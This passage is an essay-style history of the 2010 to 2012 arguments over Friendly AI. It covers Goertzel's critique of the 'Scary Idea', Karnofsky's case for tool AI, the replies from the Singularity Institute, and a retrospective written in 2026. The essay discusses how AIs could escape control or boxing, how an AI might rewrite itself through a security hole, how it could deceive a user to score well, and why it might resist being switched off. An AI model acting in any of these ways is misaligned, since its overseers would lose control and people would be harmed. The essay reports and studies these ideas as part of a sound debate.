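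Hanson also worried that predicting total war could help to cause it. Groups that expect the winner to take everything have good reason to work in secret, refuse to trade and try to stop each other.

The institute's plan depended on Yudkowsky being right. If progress spreads as Hanson expected, a small team cannot protect the world by building a Friendly AI first, because its lead will not be large enough. If it doesn't spread, a small team might succeed, but a careless team might also destroy everything. Hanson had data about whole economies, but none of those economies had contained a machine that could redesign itself. Yudkowsky could describe how a takeoff might work but had no figures for how much each improvement would help with the next. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still thought it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would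 know more about the problem later.

### OpenCog and the institute

Goertzel had been closer to the institute than any other critic. In 2008, the institute and his company, Novamente, funded the launch of OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI from some of Novamente's code. He took the title of Director of Research at the institute, but writes in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog.

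This was an odd thing for the institute to fund. Yudkowsky had given up on open-source development in 2000 and had decided in 2002 that he was not ready to write code. Six years later his organisation was helping to pay for an AGI whose design nobody had proved safe. The tie weakened after Michael Vassar took over from Tyler Emerson as leader. The institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel eventually gave up the title. He stayed on as an adviser, still enjoyed the Singularity Summits and praised the institute for inviting speakers who disagreed with it, so he doesn't seem to have written out of resentment, though he was defending his own work.

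OpenCog combined several methods, including one that learned small programs and another that reasoned with probabilities. Goertzel expected the finished system to resemble a gifted but ignorant child that people would have to teach. By early 2012 the team had written perhaps half of the system.

### The Scary Idea

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote about OpenCog on his blog, and supporters of the institute's views left many comments hoping the project would fail. One wrote that anybody who went ahead without being completely sure an AGI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection with the institute, but many others made the same point more mildly. He published his reply on 29 October.

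Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that is provably not dangerous, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, as might nanotechnology and biotechnology, but rejected the claim that AGI probably would. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding the argument set out clearly, so he put it together himself from four premises and answered each one.

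1. *A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.* He found this fairly plausible but was not convinced, because a broad enough intelligence might bring with it a sense of connection to other beings.
2. *Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for ours.* He disagreed. Values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, and he expected them to go on changing alongside AGI.
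3. *Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.* He thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual.
4. *A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved Friendly will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.* He had no strong opinion about this probability. He thought it depended on features of the machine that researchers would discover by experimenting with early AGIs.

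Kruel brought the essay to Less Wrong, where the thread *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010) drew a long argument. One commenter went further than Goertzel on the first premise, claiming that no mind could become very intelligent without empathy. The commenter added that a machine that wiped people out would lose the benefits of cooperating with them, perhaps forever. Another replied that his own complete submission and support would be worth less to such a machine than his spleen. Others argued that trade protects the weaker partner only while the stronger one can't turn it into something more useful.

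Goertzel's better objection to the first premise was that nobody proposes to build a random mind. Less Wrong readers had made the same objection to Yudkowsky that August. Goertzel had raised it with Anna Salamon in 2010, when she gave a guest lecture in a course that he and his father taught at Rutgers University. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he recalls that she told the students a superhuman AGI not based on an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that he meant to build a mind with a roughly human design and a friendly-looking goal, raise it with care and make it part of society. She then argued only that the risk was not zero and the stakes were very high.

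If he remembered this correctly, she had given up the claim he was objecting to. A risk above zero is a good reason for care, but it doesn't justify telling a programmer that his work will almost certainly kill everybody. A reader in the Less Wrong thread warned against falling back on the weaker claim, using an example from climate economics. Martin Weitzman of Harvard had shown that if people are unsure even of their probabilities, the chance of a disaster may fall so slowly as its size increases that the expected loss has no limit. The critic Jim Manzi replied that, by this reasoning, somebody who knew nothing should spend everything on the danger he understood least. The reader gave murderous aliens and killer vacuum cleaners as examples of such dangers.

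In March 2012 Kaj Sotala tried to supply what was missing in a draft paper, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, which begins from Goertzel's account of the lecture. Sotala argued that a machine may not form the same concepts as people, so a goal that looks friendly to the builders may mean something else to the machine. His argument is close to Yudkowsky's about smiley faces, and it applies to an AGI designed with good intentions. It still doesn't show how often a careful upbringing would fail to correct the mistake.

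On the second premise, Goertzel seems to have answered a different claim. Yudkowsky meant that leaving out one part of human values can spoil the result, not that those values break easily as societies change. For instance, an AI that knew everything people enjoy, but not that they get bored, might give them the same experience for ever. As one commenter put it, the trouble is getting roughly human values into a machine at all, and most programmers underestimate how hard that is. Goertzel himself wrote later in the essay that human values are fuzzy, shifting and hard to put into words. He used this to argue against hoping for a proof of safety, but it is also a reason to expect builders to get those values wrong.

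Most of the argument about the other two premises was about testing. Some of the institute's defenders argued from experience with ordinary software that programs nearly always have bugs in their untested parts, and that nobody could have tested whether a self-improving AGI would spare humanity. One sceptic thought it was crazy to fear bugs and therefore test less. The defenders answered that engineers could test the components separately, but that running the whole program might set off a takeoff even in a laboratory. The sceptic replied that people able to build an intelligent machine could surely also build something to hold it. He added that while one team was looking for a proof, another would probably get a machine working.

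Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that a team build AIs with IQs of about 180 to 220 and not let them improve themselves. These AIs would design a provably Friendly AI, and people would check the proof. He thought this was safer than waiting for a proof before building anything, because the team would be more likely to stay ahead of reckless rivals. Others asked how the team would limit an AI's IQ, or stop it from finding a security hole and rewriting itself.

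The compromise, like Goertzel's whole approach, works only if there is a period when machines are intelligent enough to be worth studying but not yet able to escape control. His case therefore depends more on his belief that progress would be gradual than on anything he wrote about random minds or fragile values. Neither he nor the institute's defenders gave much evidence about whether that belief was correct.

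Goertzel had promised to revise his essay if someone sent him a link to a clear statement of the argument. Readers offered Yudkowsky's 44-page chapter from *Global Catastrophic Risks* and a list of blog posts. One critic, who had already read nearly all of them, complained that most people never would, and that the institute's supporters would then call those people unfit to judge. Kruel again asked for the variables, the formulas and research by outsiders.

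### Proof and experiment

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He argued that a proof about a computer assumes something about physics, and physicists keep revising their ideas. He gave the example that aliens might be waiting to eat humanity as soon as it reaches an IQ of 333, which no theorem can rule out. He added that nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into an exact mathematical goal, and he suspected that any intelligent system with realistic computing power would be unpredictable to some extent.

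The points about physics and aliens don't seriously weaken Yudkowsky's proposal, because he hoped to prove something narrower. In a March 2010 post, Goertzel (2010) had himself quoted Yudkowsky's explanation that the proof would be about the AI's own reasoning, not about what happens in the physical world. It would show that the AI keeps pursuing the same goal, as well as it can given what it believes, however often it rewrites itself. Goertzel was sympathetic enough to sketch a design for which he thought this could be proved, and he completed part of a proof. He considered another of his designs, GOLEM, closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had published, but it would need far more computing power than anyone had.

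His other two points are more serious. Proving that a machine will keep its goal doesn't show that the goal is good, so the proof would not solve the problem of human values. And if the designs that people can prove things about need impossibly large computers, the proofs would not help anyone building a real machine.

The best reason for wanting a proof is that small risks add up. Michael Wilson, who ran research at a company called Bitphase AI, explained on an AGI mailing list that an AI which repeatedly rewrites itself must not make a mistake in any rewrite. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal survives a hundred rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance would be higher if errors could be noticed and repaired. Wilson accepted that builders might have to rely on probabilities and could then take precautions, but he thought a proof was better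 if they could get one. The institute's hope depended on the proof itself containing no errors, and one commenter on Less Wrong thought a proof of that size would be as likely to contain bugs as the program.

Goertzel proposed that researchers follow the usual method of science. They would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, household robots, scientists' assistants and video game characters, study their thinking and ethical behavior, and develop a theory of both. Humanity, by then knowing far more than anyone did in 2010, would decide together what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI, pause because the risks were too great, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technology under control.

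The attraction of this approach is that researchers would find out when they were wrong. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky later made a related objection to the institute, that untested plans usually fail, and most safety researchers now do experiment on working systems. But Goertzel undermined the last step of his own proposal. He listed a pause as one of humanity's options, then wrote a few paragraphs later that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress whatever anyone said. If that is so, people would continue developing AGI even if the experiments showed it was too dangerous.

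The Nanny was a way around this, because a machine could enforce a decision that people would not keep. In an April 2011 interview, *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*, Goertzel said he was sure he could design one that worked properly. Anissimov, who worked for the institute, challenged that claim. A Less Wrong reader thought Anissimov was right, but agreed with Goertzel that building a Nanny would probably require less understanding than building a full Friendly AI whose goals stayed stable while it rewrote itself.

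Goertzel also argued that delaying AGI kills people. AGI could help cure diseases and extend life, so he told anyone who would hold it back over speculative fears, "you're killing my grandma". According to a figure raised in the Less Wrong thread, about 150,000 people die every day, which is some 55 million a year, or 0.8% of the people alive in 2010. Even if AGI would have prevented all those deaths from the day it was switched on, and even counting only people already alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Goertzel said he was unsure of the odds, so he could hardly rule out a reduction that large. But delay is worthwhile only if it improves safety, and he doubted that a search for proofs would.

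In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, but looked for ways to make it more probable. They suggested teaching an AGI ethics in stages, as people teach children, and keeping the early rounds of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also recommended developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later, but a team in a hurry will find it hard to keep those early rounds slow.

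### The dialogue of 2012

After the essay appeared, Anissimov told Goertzel that he would write out a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea. Goertzel was still waiting for it in March 2012. By then he was corresponding with Luke Muehlhauser, who had begun the exchange in January by listing what they agreed on. Both thought that AGI was likely that century and would transform the world, slowly or quickly. They also agreed that it might destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened, and that a good outcome would take careful effort.

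Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed about what goals a very intelligent machine might have. Muehlhauser thought a machine whose goal was to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse would never give up that goal, because by its own standards it would have no reason to. Goertzel called the goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". He suspected that real intelligent systems could not run on explicit goals alone, since that takes too much computing, and that they would drift away from goals like this one. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this and said the institute had none for its side either.

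If he was right about the drift, it should have worried him. A system that drifts away from a goal about Mickey Mouse could equally drift away from what its builders taught it about kindness, and dropping one bad goal does not bring it any closer to caring about people. The institute's proofs were supposed to prevent this kind of drift.

Goertzel's main complaint was about intellectual honesty. He wrote that the institute's people devoted themselves to rationality, yet told him with great confidence that his work would destroy the world, without producing an argument. He asked the institute to publicly give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition many of its people shared. Some readers thought less of him after the dialogue, in which he also said he strongly suspected that precognition and extrasensory perception were real, but that has no bearing on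 this complaint.

Muehlhauser came close to doing the last of these. He said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the arguments and write up the case for whatever he still believed. He said he shared Goertzel's frustration, and wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written a paper ten years earlier like Chalmers's careful analysis of the Singularity.

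Muehlhauser had offered Goertzel a new paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012), which reviewed the basic case. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of it and found it rather dull. It says that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value, which he thought almost obvious, but it does not claim that an AGI built without a proof of safety almost certainly would. He mainly complained that the paper avoided the controversial positions that set the institute apart from other believers in the Singularity. He also had a few smaller objections. For example, the paper used the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will tend to protect themselves and seek resources whatever their goals, and Goertzel said this would hold only if AIs were competing with each other. He seems to have been mistaken, because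 even an AI with no rivals can do more towards most goals if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.

Muehlhauser's admission matters because the institute's supporters had been telling AGI builders for years that they were about to kill everyone. It doesn't show that the supporters were wrong. Goertzel said that he would stop work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, and that otherwise he would trust his own intuition over other people's. That puts the whole burden of proof on the people who might be harmed. Drug companies, by contrast, have to show that a medicine is reasonably safe before they sell it. Goertzel could fairly reply that regulators ask drug companies for clinical trials, not mathematical proof.

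### Pei Wang, Nick Szabo and later disputes

Muehlhauser published a similar dialogue with Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, in April 2012. Wang thought of intelligence as adapting to the world with too little knowledge and too few resources. A system like that keeps acquiring new goals from experience, and these can outweigh the ones it started with, so he thought its education would matter at least as much as its design. He did not believe that anyone could guarantee its safety in advance, or that researchers should stop until they could. His argument is more precise than Goertzel's remarks about the Cosmos, but it has the same weakness, since later experience could presumably undo the effects of a system's education as well as its design.

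Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, thought discussion of an AGI's goals was too vague to be useful and wanted people to work on computer security instead. Good encryption keeps out attackers no matter how intelligent they are or what they want. If engineers could make computers equally safe against hostile software, nobody would need to know what an AI was trying to do. Wei Dai, who had worked on cryptography, replied in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012). He had once hoped for the same thing but had concluded that encryption was an exception. Szabo had cited a 2004 report about protecting Windows XP from viruses, yet eight years later malicious software still got into the latest systems easily. Even programs written specially for security had serious flaws. Dai's examples count against relying on security alone, but they are also a problem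 for the institute, because they show how often careful programmers make mistakes when trying to write something safe.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a blunter version of the Scary Idea. Goertzel agreed with them that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause human extinction, but he objected, as he had in 2010, to concluding from that uncertainty that everyone will die.

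## GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky on Friendly AI and tool AI, 2011 to 2012

Unlike Legg and Goertzel, Holden Karnofsky was not defending his own plans to build AGI. He was a former hedge fund employee who had co-founded GiveWell, and people who used its research kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. His first published view, in June 2010, was that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the institute wasn't a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell 2010). GiveWell then concentrated on areas such as international aid. When it later started GiveWell Labs, which could look at any cause, he needed to give its readers a fuller answer.

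Karnofsky wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted to Less Wrong on 11 May 2012, that GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He thought that withholding money would probably serve the institute's own mission better than donating, though he accepted that it should perhaps have some funding. He considered existential risk a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund for future grants.

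The post criticises the institute's research plan in its first half and the organisation in its second. GiveWell endorsed the conclusion, but Karnofsky alone took responsibility for the arguments. Kruel had commented on a draft, as had Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser, who had also seen a draft, told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or mistakes that the institute had never answered in clear writing.

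### A proof that nobody can test

In his first objection, Karnofsky granted the institute nearly everything it hoped for. He supposed that it had built an AGI far more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that the AGI's goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of a disaster at more than 90% if the institute then switched the AGI on.

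Karnofsky took his main illustration from Wei Dai. Cryptographers also prove that their systems are secure, but Dai noted that even after decades of research, some of these systems fail because the proof contains an error or its definition of "security" leaves something out. Dai expected Friendliness to be harder to prove, without decades in which to practice. Another Less Wrong reader later explained how a system with a correct proof can still be insecure. The proof may assume a perfect source of random numbers, or treat a computation as pure mathematics, when a real chip takes time and gives off heat that an eavesdropper can measure to work out a secret key.

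Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the danger. The programmers might fail to capture their values in the formal definition, or the values themselves might lead to catastrophe even if captured exactly. The machine might also have a flawed picture of the world, and the flaw might show only after the machine had greatly changed its surroundings. His underlying belief was that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, meaning regular outside tests that show people whether their work is succeeding.

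Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%. If the plan can fail in four independent ways (an error in the proof, a bad definition, bad values or a bad picture of the world), each would need about a 44% chance of happening for the total to reach 90%. That seems high for mistakes that a hundred experts have looked for, but the experts would be checking a kind of machine that nobody had run, and there may be more than four ways to fail.

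Yudkowsky answered in June with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many sensible people would miss something. He argued that the human mind is complicated but not infinitely so, which limits how many things people want and how many ways there are to get them wrong. He said a proof of stable goals would not guarantee safety, since the programmers also had to choose the right goals, but that disaster was certain without such a proof. He wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong.

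The last condition is a significant concession, since Karnofsky was worried about the penalty for guessing wrong. A finite problem can still be too hard to get right the first time. Google's Chrome browser doesn't rewrite its own code, as a self-improving AI would, but one commenter mentioned that someone had recently broken into it by chaining together 14 bugs.

Muehlhauser published a longer answer in July, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, and that perhaps nobody would be altruistic enough to build one instead of an AI that would make them king of the universe. But he thought an AGI that nobody had tried to make Friendly would almost certainly be worse. He therefore saw a poor chance of success as no reason to give up unless somebody had a safer alternative, and he took Karnofsky's alternative to be the "tool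 AI" of the second objection. Karnofsky replied that even if tools were no safer, there might be other approaches the institute had not thought of.

Muehlhauser's argument also assumes that a failed attempt is no worse than no attempt. Readers questioned this in a separate thread, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* (2012). They argued that an AI with no interest in people might kill them, while one designed around human values, but with one plus sign in place of a minus, might keep them alive in misery. Nobody in the thread could say how likely such a near miss was, but Muehlhauser's argument holds only if it is fairly unlikely.

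### From Google Maps to tool AI

The second and third objections go back to a phone call on 10 May 2011 between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's major donors. They continued by email until late June and then published the exchange. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who was also on the call, replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. He also thought that Google or Facebook might develop something in the next few years that changed everybody's idea of an intelligent system. Karnofsky said that designing safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before the Internet.

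Karnofsky could not see why an AGI should have to act at all. He wrote Tallinn a few lines of program code for what he called a "Google Maps AGI", which would do the following:

1. Work out from the user's request what would count as a good outcome.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict what would happen if somebody carried it out.
3. Score each prediction and keep the best action found so far.
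4. Report the best action to the user, with its predicted effects.

Only the second step needed abilities that people and computers didn't already have. Karnofsky expected scientists to work out how people make predictions and then run the same method on better hardware with more data.

Tallinn replied that such a machine would be unstable, because anybody could connect it to a trivial "master" program that kept asking it what to do next and then did it. He imagined one that asked which data packets to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because its owner could use it to take over the world. He saw little reason for the owner to let it act by itself. Tallinn answered that rival groups would be under strong pressure to reduce the time their machines spent waiting for people, and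 that developers would naturally use an early AGI to help improve its own code.

In the 2012 post, Karnofsky turned this into a pair of definitions:

- A *tool* first calculates which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a set of data. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and some alternatives.
- An *agent* makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

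Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky thought that almost all software either worked like this or easily could. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best guesses with a score for each.

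The institute had written about "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, but Karnofsky thought the institute always pictured it as an agent locked in a box. His tool would have no wishes, so it would not want to get out. It could still make mistakes, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. People could inspect its reasoning and test its advice. They could even ask it how to build a safe agent, which might make all earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. Its owners could also let it improve itself for a fixed number of rounds, then stop and have a better tool.

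The institute seemed to assume that an AGI would be an agent. Karnofsky considered even a carefully designed agent very dangerous. He therefore concluded that any effect the institute's work had on the risk of human extinction would be to increase it, though he thought no effect was much more likely.

### Yudkowsky's reply on tools

Yudkowsky thought "just make suggestions" sounds safe only because it is stated in English. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he went through Karnofsky's program and asked how each part would work.

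No computer can consider every possible action. Even a program that plans car journeys has to use shortcuts, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. A harder problem may call for original research. Mathematicians took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20. To do this, they had to understand the structure of the puzzle and invent a new method. Yudkowsky argued that a machine would also have to invent methods and write programs to make better plans than people do. A commenter pointed out that a system which does this is much more useful and much riskier than a chess program with a fixed way of searching.

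Reporting the answer is also difficult. Justifying a move by the chess computer Deep Blue would have required showing billions of possible continuations. A tool might report that a certain DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, and nobody would be able to check. If the designers then score plans partly on whether people understand them, the tool has to select wording for its effect on people.

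Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. In another thread, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a commenter explains that the suicide itself does not count towards the machine's score. The answer scores highest because it is technically correct and cheap. Scoring the final outcome instead would not solve the problem, because the machine might then tell the patient something false that led him to do what it had scored as best.

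The example is contrived, and Karnofsky wanted a fixed display with no goals. A fixed display works for a map because the programmers already know what a driver needs to see. But a plan for reforming an economy would have millions of effects, and something has to select which to mention.

Yudkowsky also argued that a tool would need the same specialists as an agent. Both kinds of machine must, for example, predict the world and identify the user within their model of it. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that an expert in selling oranges could not help to sell bananas. He thought that even if people did choose tools, specialists in Friendly AI were the ones who could say how much safety that choice added.

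Karnofsky had complained that the institute had published almost nothing about tool AI. Yudkowsky replied that Good, Vinge and Minsky had not considered it the obvious answer either, and that the leading AI textbook discussed the risks for three and a half pages without mentioning it. He added that much software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares within microseconds, because waiting for a person would cost too much or add too little.

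This is a fair answer to the charge of negligence, and Yudkowsky had already discussed an AI that only answers questions. In his 2008 essay "Dreams of Friendliness", he argued that such an AI would still need goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, with some reason, since whatever directs a program's search need not be a goal of changing the world.

### The exchange about AIXI

In the comments on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Karnofsky tried to make the disagreement more exact using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its own reward. Karnofsky proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but contain no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the goal until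 the plan looked safe, then carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after it had worked repeatedly.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not represent the kind of goal Karnofsky meant. AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, and its plans are strings of output signals, so nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. He also thought that asking about a plan's effects would not be enough, because every action has a vast number of effects and the machine would need to identify the ones people care about. A plan to free computer storage, for instance, might overwrite everybody's music.

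Karnofsky accepted that these problems sounded hard, but said that programmers regularly solved them. His example was Google Maps, which has limited inputs and doesn't think like a person, yet makes useful predictions and displays them clearly. He asked why AGI should be the first kind of software that people could develop more safely by theory than by trial.

In reply, Yudkowsky cited the winning entry in Netflix's competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 different methods, so nobody could easily explain why it recommended a particular film. He hoped to keep parts of his own AI understandable, and expected this to account for perhaps 30% of the total difficulty. He also complained that arguments from comparison turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side has a favourite example and sees no reason to accept the other's.

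Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix programmers had good ways of seeing what their system was doing, and asked for cases in which the tool approach had failed. A reader suggested encryption software and the space shuttle's navigation programs, whose developers try to establish that the software is safe before using it, but added that they still run the parts separately first. These examples therefore don't settle Karnofsky's question. Yudkowsky was right about AIXI, but Karnofsky had chosen it only because it was unusually precise.

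### How many things have to be true

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario required far more assumptions than it appeared to. Friendliness theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before less general AI had transformed the world or produced better ideas about safety. He had told Tallinn that a specialised "philosopher AI" might quickly make the institute's work obsolete. For the theory to matter, it also had to be possible for an AI to be intelligent without being Friendly. Programmers seemed to have judged Watson's intelligence by whether it gave the same answers as a well-informed person, and Siri's by whether it was helpful. Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up looking meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

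Karnofsky gave less weight to the more familiar doubts about how soon AGI would arrive, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people at all. On the last point, he noted that people would like to eradicate mosquitoes, at least from some places, but have not managed it and might prefer to trade with them if they could. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if these doubts had been the only objections.

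Tallinn had made the same complaint about Karnofsky. For the tool scenario to make the institute irrelevant, he argued, the first AGI would have to be a tool, have no harmful side effects, and not be usable for creating another kind of AGI. He gave this combination less than a 10% chance because of the number of conditions, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, because he thought weaker AI would most likely overtake the institute's work before any AGI existed. But Tallinn had identified a tension, because if people know as little about the future of AI as Karnofsky believed, they should also doubt that tools are the natural default.

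In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser says that the institute did not mean to develop one theory regardless of events. It wanted a team that could judge, among other things, which research would stay relevant. He gave a version of the case for such a team in four steps:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily.
2. They will not necessarily do what people like. Even advanced tools may be unsafe, and owners will have strong economic reasons to turn them into agents.
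3. Research and cooperation can improve the odds.
4. People should start now, because the work may take a long time and hardly anybody was doing it.

None of this requires a hard takeoff. Muehlhauser also described how machines could quickly come to dominate even if none of them improved itself. If computers were already plentiful when somebody worked out the software for general intelligence, people could turn one AI into ten billion as fast as they could copy it.

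This is a stronger case than the institute's original one, because it needs fewer assumptions, but it still doesn't show that donors should fund this particular team. Karnofsky said in his response that the institute might be trying to build a Friendly AI itself, to develop a theory for others to use, or to reduce the risks from AGI in whatever way it could. He argued that the broader the mission, the harder it was for donors to say what the institute should produce, and the more impressive its people would have to be. He had offered to read 50,000 words of authorised replies. The institute used about 14,000 of them and did not change his mind.

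Muehlhauser and Karnofsky also disagreed about incentives. Muehlhauser wrote that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had already argued that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore Friendliness theory, since using it would slow the project down, and that the world would in that case need security measures to stop such people. When a reader asked about banning dangerous research, Muehlhauser replied that nuclear weapons need rare materials, while AI research needs only "a few computers", and that inspectors would struggle to recognise a dangerous program.

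Karnofsky's answer deals well with a power-hungry fanatic but doesn't address a well-meaning company that thinks its agent is safe enough and would gladly use better safety methods if they were available.

### Why neither side relied on a tiny chance

Some supporters told Karnofsky that, with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He considered this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim gives him five dollars. The victim hardly believes him, but if the number is large enough, multiplying it by even a very small probability gives an enormous expected loss. Someone who acts on that calculation would pay, and would pay again if another stranger named a bigger number.

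Karnofsky had explained his objection to this kind of reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He accepted the goal of maximising expected value, but objected to taking a rough estimate at face value instead of combining it with what one already believed about similar opportunities. If the uncertainty in both follows a bell curve, the right combination is an average that weights each figure by one divided by the square of its margin of error.

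Suppose that the good charities do per dollar follows a bell curve centered on 1 unit, give or take 1. A well-studied charity with an estimated value of 10, also give or take 1, has a value of 5.5 after adjusting toward the typical charity. A speculative charity with an estimated value of 1,000, give or take 1,000, has an adjusted value of about 1.001, so the well-studied charity ranks far higher. This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes hugely effective charities almost impossible. If a few charities really are a thousand times better than the rest, a donor should take even weak evidence for one of them more seriously.

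The institute's leading figures also rejected the tiny-chance argument. Karnofsky cited comments to that effect by Vassar and Yudkowsky, and Muehlhauser wrote that the institute did not think the probability was tiny. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Yudkowsky wrote that a claim is not improbable just because its consequences are large. Global warming, for example, would have very large consequences, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat.

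He was right about that, but his point was only about the chance of a disaster. Karnofsky complained that Muehlhauser had shown how valuable it would be to deal with AI risk, but not how likely a donor was to make a difference. Once the institute had stopped arguing from tiny probabilities, it needed evidence of that likelihood too.

### The predictions in 2026

For a while events seemed to favour Karnofsky. Large language models such as GPT-4 learn mainly by predicting how text continues, and *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) argued that such a system could keep becoming more intelligent without being an agent. That April, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) asked whether anybody could now settle the dispute. One reader answered that both sides had been fairly wrong, because the new models were much more general than Karnofsky's side had expected but hardly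 behaved like agents.

By 2026 people widely used models of this kind as agents. An ordinary program prompts the model for the next action, such as running a command or opening a web page, then carries it out, adds the result to the text and repeats the process. This is essentially Tallinn's master program. Developers also train the models to carry out long tasks, so the ability to act no longer comes only from the program around them.

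Karnofsky was right that software can separate calculating from acting, and the first widely used language models mostly gave advice. But he was wrong to expect people to keep the two separate, and Tallinn and Muehlhauser had correctly explained why they wouldn't. An agent that can do a day's programming by itself is worth far more than a tool that stops for approval at every step, and a company that insists on the stops may lose its customers. The companies still proceeded roughly as Karnofsky had suggested in the discussion of AIXI, trying the models as advisers first and automating more as they came to trust them. They did so under commercial pressure, which his plan had not included.

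Both sides were mistaken about how people would build such machines. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that a program could hardly learn general intelligence by trial and error, because it would need a perfect simulation of the real world. He expected researchers to understand intelligence first and program it afterwards. Instead, developers trained very large networks on huge amounts of text, and they still don't understand in detail how these networks work. Yudkowsky had described a specialist who could read an AI's equations and see what it would do. The equations for training a language model are fairly short, but nobody can predict the finished model's behaviour by reading them. Amodei's guess that Google or Facebook might change everyone's idea of intelligent systems was closer, since researchers at Google published the basic design of these models in 2017.

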